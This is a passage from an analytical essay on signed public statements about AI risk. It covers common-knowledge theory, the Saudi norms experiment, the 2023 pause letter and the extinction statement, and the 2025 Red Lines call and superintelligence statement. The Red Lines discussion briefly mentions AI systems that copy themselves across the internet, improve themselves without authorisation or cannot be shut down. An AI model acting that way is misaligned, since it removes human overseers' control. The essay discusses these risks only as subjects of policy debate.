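A joint statement can get people past a gap in the thresholds. In the altered group, one researcher has a threshold of 0 and two have a threshold of 2. If these three publish their names on the same morning, each of the two cautious researchers has two others alongside her, which meets her threshold. The researcher with a threshold of 3 then sees three names and can join, and the rest follow. No one's threshold has changed, but no cautious person has had to speak in public before the others.

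The organisers have to collect the signatures in private. They can show a hesitant person the names they already have, as the Center for AI Safety seems to have done when it approached well-known experts first, or promise to publish only if enough people sign. When more than 350 names then appear together, researchers who would speak only after 50 or 200 colleagues had done so can now speak, even if nobody was willing to be the second or third.

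The model counts every person equally. That is unrealistic here, because Hinton's name may reassure a doctoral student more than the names of 50 other students.

A narrow text also makes it clearer what its signers believe. Chwe pointed out that common knowledge requires people to know how others understand a message, as well as that they received it. Suppose 1,000 people sign a letter with five demands, and each overlooks one demand she rejects. All 1,000 might have rejected the same one, so the signatures don't prove that anyone supports any particular demand. If the letter makes a single claim, a signer who rejects it has nothing else in the text to endorse, so readers can be fairly confident that she believes it. They can't be certain, since Schneier signed the extinction statement without thinking enough about the word "extinction".

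### An experiment in Saudi Arabia

Bursztyn and colleagues tested what happens when people find out that others agree with them. In October 2017 they invited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same area. On average, each man knew 15 of the others in his group. The men answered questions anonymously on their phones, including whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Then they guessed how many of the others had agreed, with a 20-dollar gift card for the closest guess. Overall, 87 per cent agreed, but about three-quarters of the men guessed too low.

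The researchers then showed a random half of the men a chart of how their group had answered. Afterwards every man chose between a five-dollar gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Among those who had not seen the chart, 23 per cent chose the job service. Seeing the chart raised that share by 9 percentage points.

The increase came from the men who had underestimated the others. Without the chart, only 21 per cent of them signed up, and the chart raised that rate by 57 per cent, to about a third. Among men who had not guessed too low, the rate was 31 per cent, and the chart made no difference. If the chart had simply advertised the idea of women working, it should have affected both groups.

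Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men. About 16 per cent of the wives of men who had seen the chart had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other wives. About 6 per cent had had an interview, compared with 1 per cent. The sample was too small to establish whether more of the first group had found work. The figures rely on the husbands' reports, and about 24 per cent of the original sample had dropped out.

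The men might have told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues ran a national survey of about 1,500 married men. In it, 82 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, and 92 per cent underestimated that share. The researchers asked some of the men only how many statements on a list they supported, so that nobody could tell which ones. Comparing the answers for lists with and without the statement about women's work gave an estimate of 80 per cent support, almost the same as the direct answers.

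In another experiment, a company offered about 300 women a day's work conducting interviews, from home or in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. Only 18 per cent chose the malls. Among women the company had told about the 82 per cent, the share was 15 percentage points higher.

A later survey of students at King Saud University, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely reproduced the finding that people underestimate support for women working. But the pattern was markedly different for questions about how a woman's job affects her family. People's accuracy in estimating others' opinions can vary even between closely related questions, so evidence about one worry over AI may not apply to another.

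The experiment supports only part of the case for signed statements. Each man looked at the chart on his own phone and couldn't know who else had seen it, so the researchers corrected his beliefs about others without creating common knowledge. They also published no names. An anonymous poll of AI researchers might therefore have had some of the same effect as the extinction statement, though a nervous student couldn't have learned from it that her own professor was worried.

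### Were AI researchers hiding their worries?

The Saudi men were hiding a majority opinion from each other, whereas worried AI researchers may really have been a minority. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a year before the extinction statement, and its results cover 327 researchers, about 5 per cent of those who had published enough to qualify.

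Of those who took a side, 36 per cent agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some respondents commented that they would have agreed with a less extreme comparison, so the share with serious worries was probably higher. But respondents could agree without thinking such a catastrophe was likely, and the sample overrepresented Americans and probably Twitter users.

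Over a third is far more than the "handful of doomers" that Hendrycks said people imagined. But did researchers also imagine only a handful? Michael and colleagues asked respondents to guess how their peers would answer, and some guesses were badly wrong. Respondents expected 47 per cent to believe that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 per cent did. They expected 53 per cent to want the field to use more insights from neighbouring sciences, and 82 per cent did.

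Respondents were much better at judging opinion on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey deliberately left undefined. Of those surveyed, 58 per cent thought that AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for the field, and 57 per cent thought that recent work was a significant step towards it. Respondents had predicted a similar split. Michael and colleagues point out misjudgements throughout their paper, but mention none in their discussion of the catastrophe question.

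This counts against the idea that researchers kept quiet because they misjudged each other. But a researcher who correctly believes that two-thirds of her colleagues disagree with her may still keep quiet because she worries about her next job, and Krueger testified that researchers did fear for their careers. A list of famous names would make it safer for her to speak, even if she learned nothing new from it about how many people agreed with her.

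Krueger's account is one person's recollection. He spoke openly for over a decade and is now a professor in Montreal, so breaking the taboo did not end every career, although anyone it drove out of the field would be less likely to give such an account. He also said that researchers had become more concerned over time, and ChatGPT had come out only six months before the statement. Some signers may have been newly worried rather than newly willing to admit it, and their signatures don't show which.

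Telling these explanations apart would have required surveying AI researchers before and after May 2023 about whether they took the risk of extinction seriously, how many of their colleagues they thought did, and whether they would say so at work. More accurate guesses about colleagues would support the Center's theory, but if only the researchers' own worry had grown, it would be more likely that they had changed their minds. No survey of the whole field seems to have asked all three questions both before and after that date.

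### When publishing a shared worry doesn't help

A list of names can also show that a group is weaker than people thought. Suppose 20 researchers speak openly because each assumes at least 50 colleagues agree. An organiser then publishes a letter with only 10 signatures. Some of the 20 may decide they have less support than they assumed and go quiet. Their opponents, who had been unsure how many people they faced, can now cite the list as evidence that the group is small.

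Even a long list of signers may understate how many people agree with a statement. Michael and colleagues counted 6,323 people who had published enough to qualify for their survey. If 36 per cent of them thought an AI catastrophe plausible, that would be almost 2,300 people in one branch of AI. The extinction statement began with several hundred signers from all of AI and other fields. Readers could not tell how many of those who hadn't signed had refused and how many had never heard of it.

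Aumann proved that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their later estimates of some event are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. The theorem doesn't imply that the signers of the extinction statement must agree on how likely extinction is, because their signatures don't reveal their estimates.

People who share a worry still have to choose a remedy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a couple who lose each other in a four-floor department store. Both want to meet, and both know the other does. But if each picks a floor at random, they have only a one in four chance of meeting. They do better if one place is the obvious choice, such as a coffee bar they both like.

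The heads of three competing AI companies signed the extinction statement, so each could see that the others acknowledged the danger. That helped any who wanted to talk about extinction but didn't want to be the only one. A company willing to slow down only if its competitors did would have needed to know much more, including what the others would accept as slowing down and when they would start.

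## What was the 2023 pause letter's concrete demand meant to achieve?

Two months before the extinction statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", immediately and for at least six months. A company that will slow down only if its competitors do needs to know what they would all stop doing, and from when. The letter proposed an answer to both questions. It is dated 22 March 2023, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4, and became public a week later.

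The letter called for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors". If the labs couldn't arrange that quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Companies could keep selling their existing systems, and the letter encouraged them to make those systems safer and easier to understand. It also quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit the growth of computing power, agreed with it, and added, "That point is now."

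The letter asked the labs and independent experts to use the pause to write and adopt shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. It also asked developers to help policymakers with seven longer-term measures: new regulators for AI, tracking of the most capable systems and the largest computing facilities, watermarks to identify synthetic content, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. The full text therefore comes close to a programme of several demands, although the headline makes a single specific one.

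| What the signers asked for | What an outsider could check | What the drafters left open |
|---|---|---|
| A pause of at least six months | Whether a company announced one, and how long it lasted | Which labs were key actors, and what would end the pause |
| No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Very little without access to the companies' computers | How to measure a system's power before training it |
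| A public and verifiable pause | Whether companies made it public | Who would verify it, and how |
| A government moratorium if the labs failed to act | Whether any government imposed one | Which governments, and how soon |
| Shared safety protocols | Whether the labs published them and hired auditors | What would count as safe "beyond a reasonable doubt" |
| Seven governance measures | Whether new regulators or liability laws existed | Their powers, budgets and deadlines |

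Developers couldn't apply the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" directly, because they don't know exactly how powerful a system will be until they have trained it. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (31 March 2023) suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy, which a company can estimate in advance. But it didn't give a figure, and OpenAI hadn't published the one for GPT-4, so OpenAI's competitors could only guess what the limit was.

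A limit on computation would also have left some progress unrestricted. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that size was no longer the main reason models were becoming more useful. Developers were gaining more by linking models together and connecting them to other software, which they could have kept doing during a pause.

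The safety standard, "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", was even harder to apply. A footnote in the letter cited the OECD's AI principles as precedent, but these require only that AI systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk". Cars can meet that weaker standard even though they kill people, but few would call them safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

### Did the organisers expect a pause?

Six months after the letter, no company had paused. FLI's Max Tegmark said in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) that he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause", and he told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies. He said his key goal had been to "make people feel safe" discussing whether to slow down, because many were anxious about AI but afraid of looking like Luddites.

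FLI had sounded more hopeful when it launched the letter in March. Its staff wrote in the FAQs that their "central hope" was for the competing companies to pause and work out how to proceed more safely. They believed that the companies would like a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to take one alone, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. They also mentioned the aim that Tegmark later described, writing that the letter had given voice to "a huge undercurrent of concern" and could help build political will. But in September he presented the conversation, rather than the pause, as the main goal.

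The two accounts are compatible, since people can hope for something they don't expect. But Tegmark gave his after the pause had failed to happen, when it was convenient to say he hadn't expected one. FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, some of whom may have been more optimistic than Tegmark.

The letter was a real demand if Tegmark wanted the companies to pause, even if he never expected them to. A family that petitions a dictator to release a prisoner is making a real demand too, however slim the chances. Tegmark does seem to have wanted a pause. The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"* reports that in September he still wanted developers to pause work on more powerful models until they could meet agreed safety standards. He also didn't tell Albergotti that he had asked for a pause to make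 smaller measures look moderate, which is another reason people make demands they expect to be refused.

But a drafter's expectations can affect how detailed a demand is. If FLI had expected the companies to comply, it would have needed to tell them right away which training runs to stop, but it could leave that for later, as it did, if it expected a debate. The drafters may also have left out the detail because they were in a hurry. Either way, readers who took the letter for a plan and spent weeks arguing about whether it would work had some reason to feel misled by Tegmark's account.

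### What the early signers wanted

Within weeks of the letter, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked some signatories why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they emailed the first 100 signatories whose addresses were public, along with nearly all the early signatories at MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, a response rate of about 26 per cent. They interviewed 21 people, and others filled in a questionnaire. The study was coursework and was not peer reviewed.

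Almost none of the participants had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, who runs a technology firm, doubted that any signer expected one. Some still liked the idea. Peter Reiner, a professor of neuroethics, thought it would be "particularly wise" to step back and let everyone breathe. But Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, considered both the request and the reasons for it wrong. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

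These signatories hoped the letter would draw attention and so influence developers, regulators or the public. Reiner thought it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to act because he didn't think a thousand signatures alone would make a difference. Joe Kwon, who researches how to make models behave as expected, would be happy if the letter drew public attention to the risks, even if the moratorium failed.

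All the signers in the study thought AI development was moving too fast, but they wanted very different things done about it. James Koppel, a software researcher, opposed developing anything more powerful than GPT-4. Perilli told the students that he did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing, although by signing the letter he had asked it to stop for six months.

These signers were much more forgiving than those in the earlier calculation, who refuse any text with a clause they reject. The computer scientist Benjamin Rosman said he had judged the letter as a whole because "obviously you don't agree with everything". If many others did the same, the tens of thousands of signatures show widespread worry about the speed of AI development, but are weak evidence of how many people wanted this particular pause.

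The interviews also support Tegmark's later account, since they took place in April and May 2023, well before the six months were up. If most early signers already doubted that a pause would happen, he could easily have doubted it too. But the people who replied may not be typical, because signers with reservations had more reason to explain themselves than those who simply agreed. The students also describe many of their results in loose terms, such as "very few" and "more than a few".

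### The effects of asking a yes-or-no question

The letter's demand that AI companies pause for six months gave the public a question anyone could answer without knowing how GPT-4 worked. It was simple enough to use in television debates and opinion polls. By September, according to Tegmark, polls showed that two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. The forum post *FLI open letter* lists coverage by the New York Times, the BBC and several American television networks. The demand alone doesn't explain this response, because Elon Musk also signed the letter, and the extinction statement later made headlines without asking for anything in particular.

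The demand also specified a six-month period, so when it ended, journalists could easily report that no pause had happened. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* said the organisers had failed to get the pause but might be succeeding in a longer effort to persuade the world to slow AI down. It credited the letter with making it more normal to express deep fears about AI, and pointed to worried voters, voluntary safety commitments by companies at the White House, and governments hurrying to finish regulations. But GPT-4 was alarming people at the same time, so it's hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway. Reiner believed the companies had slowed down, but he also thought it impossible to know.

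Tegmark and Hendrycks both wanted to make it easier for worried people to speak, but Tegmark's organisation made a demand and Hendrycks's left demands out. After the pause letter, a journalist could ask the head of an AI company why he wasn't pausing, and he had to defend himself, whereas he could respond to questions about the extinction statement by saying he had signed it, without having to justify continuing his work.

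That probably helps explain why so few people at the leading companies signed the pause letter. FLI's list of prominent signatories includes three research scientists from DeepMind, one of them an FLI co-founder, and nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. Fortune (2023) noted that the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, had signed. Neither company had a model to rival GPT-4, so a pause would have held back their larger competitors first.

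Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter's writers had lost credibility with AI developers by implying that they alone cared about humanity, which he said "hurts the cause". Hoffman's company stood to lose from a pause, but FLI needed the developers' cooperation because its first request was for them to stop voluntarily.

### Objections to the pause

Fortune (2023) reported that BCS, the British professional body for computing, called the pause unrealistic and said it would help bad actors. If only careful companies pause, careless ones gain ground. FLI's staff answered that very few companies could train such models, and that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up.

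Six months may also be too short to achieve much. FLI acknowledged that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer". A longer pause would leave more time for them, but it would give rivals more time to catch up unless they paused too. The demand therefore depended heavily on the words "all key actors" and on governments stepping in if companies refused.

FLI argued that scientists had managed something similar before. It cited the biologists who halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, and then met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on rules. The field went on to make huge progress. But those biologists were stopping their own experiments, while FLI was asking companies to stop theirs during a commercial race.

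The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* objects that a pause on building capable models could also hold back alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. Alignment researchers may need such models to make progress. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, they had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they mostly worked on theory and argued about philosophy. The objection is weak against a six-month pause, because researchers would still have had GPT-4, which they barely understood. It is much stronger against a ten-year pause, because by the end they might have learned most of what they could from GPT-4.

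Kapoor and Narayanan agreed with the signers that misinformation, lost jobs and safety problems were among the main risks of AI, but thought the letter focused on speculative versions of them. They argued that a pause would do nothing for artists whose work companies had already used without payment, or for people whom a chatbot had misdiagnosed. They also argued that the letter gave companies free advertising by exaggerating what the models could do. They preferred to regulate AI through product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for a search engine and a medical app.

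In response to the complaint that the letter drew attention away from existing harms, FLI's staff said they were deeply concerned about those harms too and had supported the European Union's AI Act. A government could adopt both a pause and consumer protection. But the letter's headline mentioned only the pause, so the reply doesn't fully answer the complaint.

The linguist Emily Bender also objected, although the first work in the letter's footnotes is a paper she co-wrote. PopSci's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* quotes her as agreeing that AI labs were in an out-of-control race. But she disputed the letter's description of the technology.

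Yudkowsky (2023) objected that the letter asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, the TIME essay explaining why he hadn't signed, he reasoned that AI had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea to its current abilities, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. Half of 60 years is 60 times FLI's six-month minimum pause. He also thought researchers would have to succeed on the first attempt, because he expected a failure to kill everyone. FLI could reply that a pause is a useful first step even if it solves nothing by itself, and Yudkowsky accepted that it would be better than no pause.

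His own demand filled many of the gaps in FLI's. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium with no exceptions for governments or armies, according to extracts in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many participants worry about AI risk. Governments would cap the computing power used to train any system, lower the cap as training methods improved, and track every specialised AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, member governments should be willing to destroy it by airstrike.

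Even some readers who shared Yudkowsky's fear of advanced AI objected to his essay. One called it insane to risk nuclear war by bombing Chinese data centres, and another feared that the essay would make AI safety advocates lose credibility. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that governments would try diplomacy and sanctions first, and that force might never be necessary. One reader pointed out that Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 without starting a war, but admitted that neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons.

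## Can a statement demand rules without saying what the rules are?

The details of Yudkowsky's proposal put off even some people who shared his fear of advanced AI. In the autumn of 2025, two campaigns avoided much of this problem by asking for a prohibition and leaving most of its details to others.

The first, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. FLI released the second, its one-sentence statement on superintelligence, a month later.

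### What the Red Lines call contains

The organisers define a red line as a prohibition on something "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Most of the call describes dangers, including engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the manipulation of children. The signers warn that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and that people may find it increasingly hard to control. They urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", but they don't say what any of the red lines should be.

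The organisers give examples in an FAQ on the campaign's website, noting that the campaign doesn't endorse any particular line and that the answers may not match every signer's views. Some of the examples restrict what people may do with AI, and others restrict what an AI system may do or be able to do. The World Economic Forum (2025) explains how this distinction affects enforcement. Governments would typically punish a forbidden use after it happened, as they do with other human conduct. For forbidden behaviour by an AI system, they might also need design rules that apply beforehand, since a penalty is little help once a system has copied itself across the internet.

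| Example in the FAQ | What negotiators would still have to settle |
|---|---|
| No AI system may decide to launch nuclear weapons | Whether a general who approves an AI's advice within a minute has made the decision himself |
| No social scoring or mass surveillance with AI | How many people a state must watch before the surveillance is "mass" |
| No uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure by hacking | Whether publishing a model for anyone to download is always "uncontrolled" |
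| No deployment of systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction | How much help is too much, given that a chemistry textbook also helps |
| No systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation | How large an improvement is "significant", and whether one approval covers all later ones |
| No systems that people can't shut down at once after losing control of them | How a developer could prove this before losing control |

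Several of these have precedents. The United States and China have agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, all 193 UNESCO member states have adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance, and AI scientists defined a red line on self-replication in Beijing in 2024.

An FAQ is also easier to revise than a signed text, because the organisers can change it without asking hundreds of people to sign again. Soon after the launch, the list had eight examples. It now has ten, with new entries on children's safety and superhuman persuasion, and the entry on hacking is much more detailed.

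The organisers were more definite about how a treaty should work. They want it to have a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee it.

### Why the organisers named no lines

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety and was a lead organiser of the call, defended the omission in online discussions. He wrote that including a specific red line would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". The core team couldn't agree on the wording, and he thought some of the versions they considered would have done more harm than good. At one point he was almost sure that putting any concrete line in the text was a bad idea.

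The organisers also hesitated for a long time over the word "extinction". They left it out because, in Segerie's judgement, most of the heads of state and organisations would have refused to sign. They wrote instead about losing "meaningful human control", which happens before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction. Early signatories had told them that policymakers would find this more concrete.

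Nobody tested a version with a red line or the word "extinction" in it, so this is an organiser's prediction that he would have lost signatures. The list of signers gives it some support. Gary Marcus, who refused to sign the extinction statement in 2023 because of that word, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. So did PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that develops it. It's hard to think of a red line on training powerful models that both would have accepted. But Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, signed both this call and FLI's demand for a prohibition on superintelligence, so a specific demand would not have put off every former head of state.

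Governments may be just as wary of detail. The Greek news site InfoCom's *Οι μεγάλες δυνάμεις απορρίπτουν τη συμφωνία για τα αυτόνομα όπλα* (2026) reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at a February 2026 summit on military AI endorsed a list of 20 principles. About 60 had endorsed a milder text at earlier summits. None of these texts was legally binding, but a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process said some countries were uneasy about supporting more specific policies. Delegates also blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, so the extra detail can't explain the whole drop.

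### The case for leaving the content open

A procedural demand leaves negotiators room to bargain. If 300 famous people had already endorsed one definition of self-replication, a government that wanted a slightly different one would have had to reject their text before talks began. Segerie doesn't think even the treaty needs to contain the technical thresholds. He would let an expert body set them and revise them as the science changes. This makes sense for AI, because a limit may be out of date by the time enough parliaments have ratified it.

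Signers don't need to be treaty experts either. The call's supporters include the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the biochemist Jennifer Doudna and the actor Stephen Fry, and few people would expect any of them to know how to word a prohibition on autonomous hacking. FLI's director, Anthony Aguirre, proposed in Communications of the ACM that scientists share what they know and politicians work towards agreement on acceptable boundaries. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, an essay about a separate one-sentence statement, similarly argues that AI researchers can judge that a technology is too dangerous to build even if they have no special ability to say when a pause should start.

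The organisers could also expect states to agree on prohibitions more easily than on other rules. HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes Segerie as saying at the launch that nations without a shared plan for AI "must at least agree on what AI must never do". Rival governments may want very different things from AI and still prefer that it doesn't help a terrorist make a virus.

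Outsiders can check whether governments meet a deadline, but the organisers gave two accounts of what should exist by the end of 2026. In the text, the signers demand an agreement on lines that are operational and enforced. In the FAQ, the organisers describe a plan in which states would endorse some first lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and hold consultations in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, either the UN General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of ministers would launch them. If every step worked, governments would end 2026 with treaty talks about to start. That outcome would fit the plan in the FAQ but fall short of the demand in the text, so observers could disagree about whether governments had succeeded.

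The timetable was ambitious in any case. Segerie recalled that some of his colleagues had expected to finish the call itself within ten days of the Paris AI summit of February 2025. He had allowed more time, but his estimate was still off by a factor of about ten. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still asking states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year.

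### Would a reader know what the signers want?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, was glad overall when the call came out, but also confused by it. "None of these lines seem very red to me," he wrote in a comment on *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*, Segerie's collection of short posts on the forum. He argued that of course everyone would like clear lines for AI, and that the central question is what they should be. The examples in the FAQ looked to him like the usual targets of AI regulation, and he couldn't tell how this call differed from any other call to regulate AI.

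To show the problem, Habryka made up three more red lines, which would prohibit AI systems that threaten the jobs of a large part of the population, say inaccurate things, or take water from places with a shortage. He thought all three were terrible policies and hoped the organisers agreed, but he saw nothing in the call from which a reader could tell that they did.

Segerie answered that the call was far from generic. The signers wanted an international agreement, which rules out a law in California, and hard prohibitions, which rule out merely asking companies to run tests. They also listed the risks they had in mind and set a date. These conditions exclude many policies, but not Habryka's invented line about jobs, which governments could write into a treaty and enforce. Mass unemployment is also one of the risks the signers list.

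Habryka also doubted that AI development contains natural thresholds for red lines. A commenter in *Smokey, This is not 'Nam*, another forum discussion, said one reason is that AI progress comes from many small improvements. Segerie replied that a threshold can be arbitrary and still be useful. He gave the example of a limit of one in 10,000 on the yearly chance of a catastrophe at a nuclear plant, and said he wouldn't care if someone added or removed a zero, as long as there was a limit. Arbitrary limits can work, as speed limits do. But engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its pumps and valves, and nobody has a comparable method for the chance that an AI system escapes human control. Segerie was also defending red lines in general, while Habryka's complaint was that this call had none.

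When pressed, Segerie did offer some more precise wording. One example, from OpenAI's safety framework, would halt development if AI sped up AI research so much that a new generation of models took a fifth of the time it had taken in 2024, and that pace lasted for several months. An outsider with access to the company's records could check that. The organisers could have borrowed this existing wording. But a signer such as a former president of Colombia could hardly have said whether a fifth was the right number, and other signers might have preferred a half or a tenth.

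His most practical answer was that the call was only a first step, and that he had just run a workshop to choose the best lines. That is a good defence if the later steps happen. The organisers report six workshops in five countries within six months, where the same six areas of risk kept coming up, including autonomous weapons, hacking and the loss of human control. Agreeing on areas is some progress, but negotiators still have to decide where the line falls within each one.

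Segerie also pointed to about 300 media mentions, which he summed up as reports that Nobel laureates want global AI regulation. He thought the coverage was worth having even if no policy followed, and it probably was, as a way to raise awareness. But his summary also supports Habryka's objection. If journalists took the call to be for "global AI regulation", they missed the difference between red lines and regulation in general.

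Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* makes the same complaint in its headline. The article notes that the lines are "still up to governments to decide" and that the only concrete offer is the three pillars for a treaty. The joke is a little unfair, since the signers set a deadline and insisted on enforcement. But they did leave others to decide what to prohibit, which is harder than agreeing that something should be prohibited.

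Diplomats can also interpret an open demand as support for whatever they already wanted. When the UN Security Council discussed AI that September, Segerie was pleased that almost all its members favoured some red lines. Guterres asked for a ban on autonomous weapons, which China and France also spoke about. These weapons had been on the UN's agenda for a decade, and Habryka thinks they have very little to do with the risk of catastrophe. Guterres also wanted to ensure that AI never makes it easier to acquire prohibited weapons. Habryka replied that current systems already give at least slight help with biological weapons, and asked if Guterres therefore wanted to ban all AI development immediately. Segerie said that the campaign had not been advocating this line, and agreed that some red lines are pretty useless. But the FAQ has a very similar example, about systems that facilitate the development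 of weapons of mass destruction, so his reply does little to separate the campaign's position from Guterres's.

David Manheim, another participant in these discussions, worried instead about enforcement. He likes red lines, but only if they are enforced. He retold a joke about managers of a shrinking reservoir who move the "do not drink below this line" sign down whenever the water level falls. More precise wording wouldn't solve that problem, since a government can ignore a precise line as easily as a vague one.

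### What earlier treaties can and can't show

The organisers cite the 1997 treaty against landmines and the 2017 treaty against nuclear weapons as evidence that determined middle powers and campaigners can produce binding law even when the largest military powers stay out. This supports their hope of starting with a coalition of willing states. It doesn't show that campaigners should leave the content of a prohibition open, because both treaties banned weapons that already existed and were easy to identify. AI campaigners first have to explain what they want to prohibit.

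A treaty without the great powers would also achieve less for AI than for landmines. Every country that gives up landmines makes some fields safer, whoever else joins. But most of the companies that train the most powerful models are in the United States and China, and a prohibition that neither country accepts would affect those companies only indirectly, for example through rules about which models they may sell in member states.

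The Biological Weapons Convention is a more awkward precedent. The organisers cite it as proof that rivals can cooperate, but it had no means of checking compliance, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. When a reader raised this, Segerie said the team had known about it and had mentioned verification and enforcement in the text for that reason. The signers therefore asked for an agreement that would be verified and enforced, without choosing what it should prohibit.

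A year after the Red Lines call, 22 politicians issued a statement with a similar design, which Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) describes. The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had brought them together. The signatories demanded compulsory tests before companies deploy advanced models, but only asked states to explore a new international institution, and didn't say how capable a model must be before that institution steps in. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), Stubb personally wanted a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but left its form open so that people who distrust the UN would have less reason to object. The organisers also chose not to ask for a pause, but the United States and China still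 didn't sign.

### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is more definite about what it wants to stop. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, not to be lifted until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". In a preamble, FLI says that it aims to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety described a very similar aim in 2023, but FLI wants to create common knowledge of support for a demand.

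The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), FLI's announcement of the statement, uses "most" instead. The difference could decide whether a particular system is legal. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who opposes the statement, expects that by about 2030 a system will have solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and be better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning, without being dangerous in the way FLI fears. Such a system might well outperform all humans on "most" cognitive tasks but not on "essentially all" of them.

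"Broad scientific consensus" is no clearer, since FLI doesn't say which scientists count or how many have to agree. They would also have to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, not only that it could be. A researcher might be satisfied with a safety method and still doubt that a company in a hurry would use it.

The public's consent should be easier to measure, but even FLI's own poll can be interpreted in different ways. In that poll, 64 per cent of American respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the current lack of regulation. Tegmark, FLI's president, told the press that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently counting everyone outside that 5 per cent as an opponent of the race. A company could interpret a poll just as generously in the other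 direction. The statement also doesn't specify whether "the public" means the American public, or who would impose the prohibition.

For some people the conditions made the text easier to sign. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* reports that when other campaigners circulated a plain statement in favour of a ban, some AI researchers who agreed with them declined to sign, partly because it included no mechanism for lifting the ban. FLI's two conditions provide one, at least in outline. But those conditions bothered Ball. According to Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball claimed he would have stayed silent if the signers had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He didn't understand how research could continue under a prohibition that lasts until someone has shown the technology to be safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a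 former OpenAI researcher, was surprised, because he had assumed the drafters added the conditions as a compromise for people like Ball.

### Who signed it, compared with 2023

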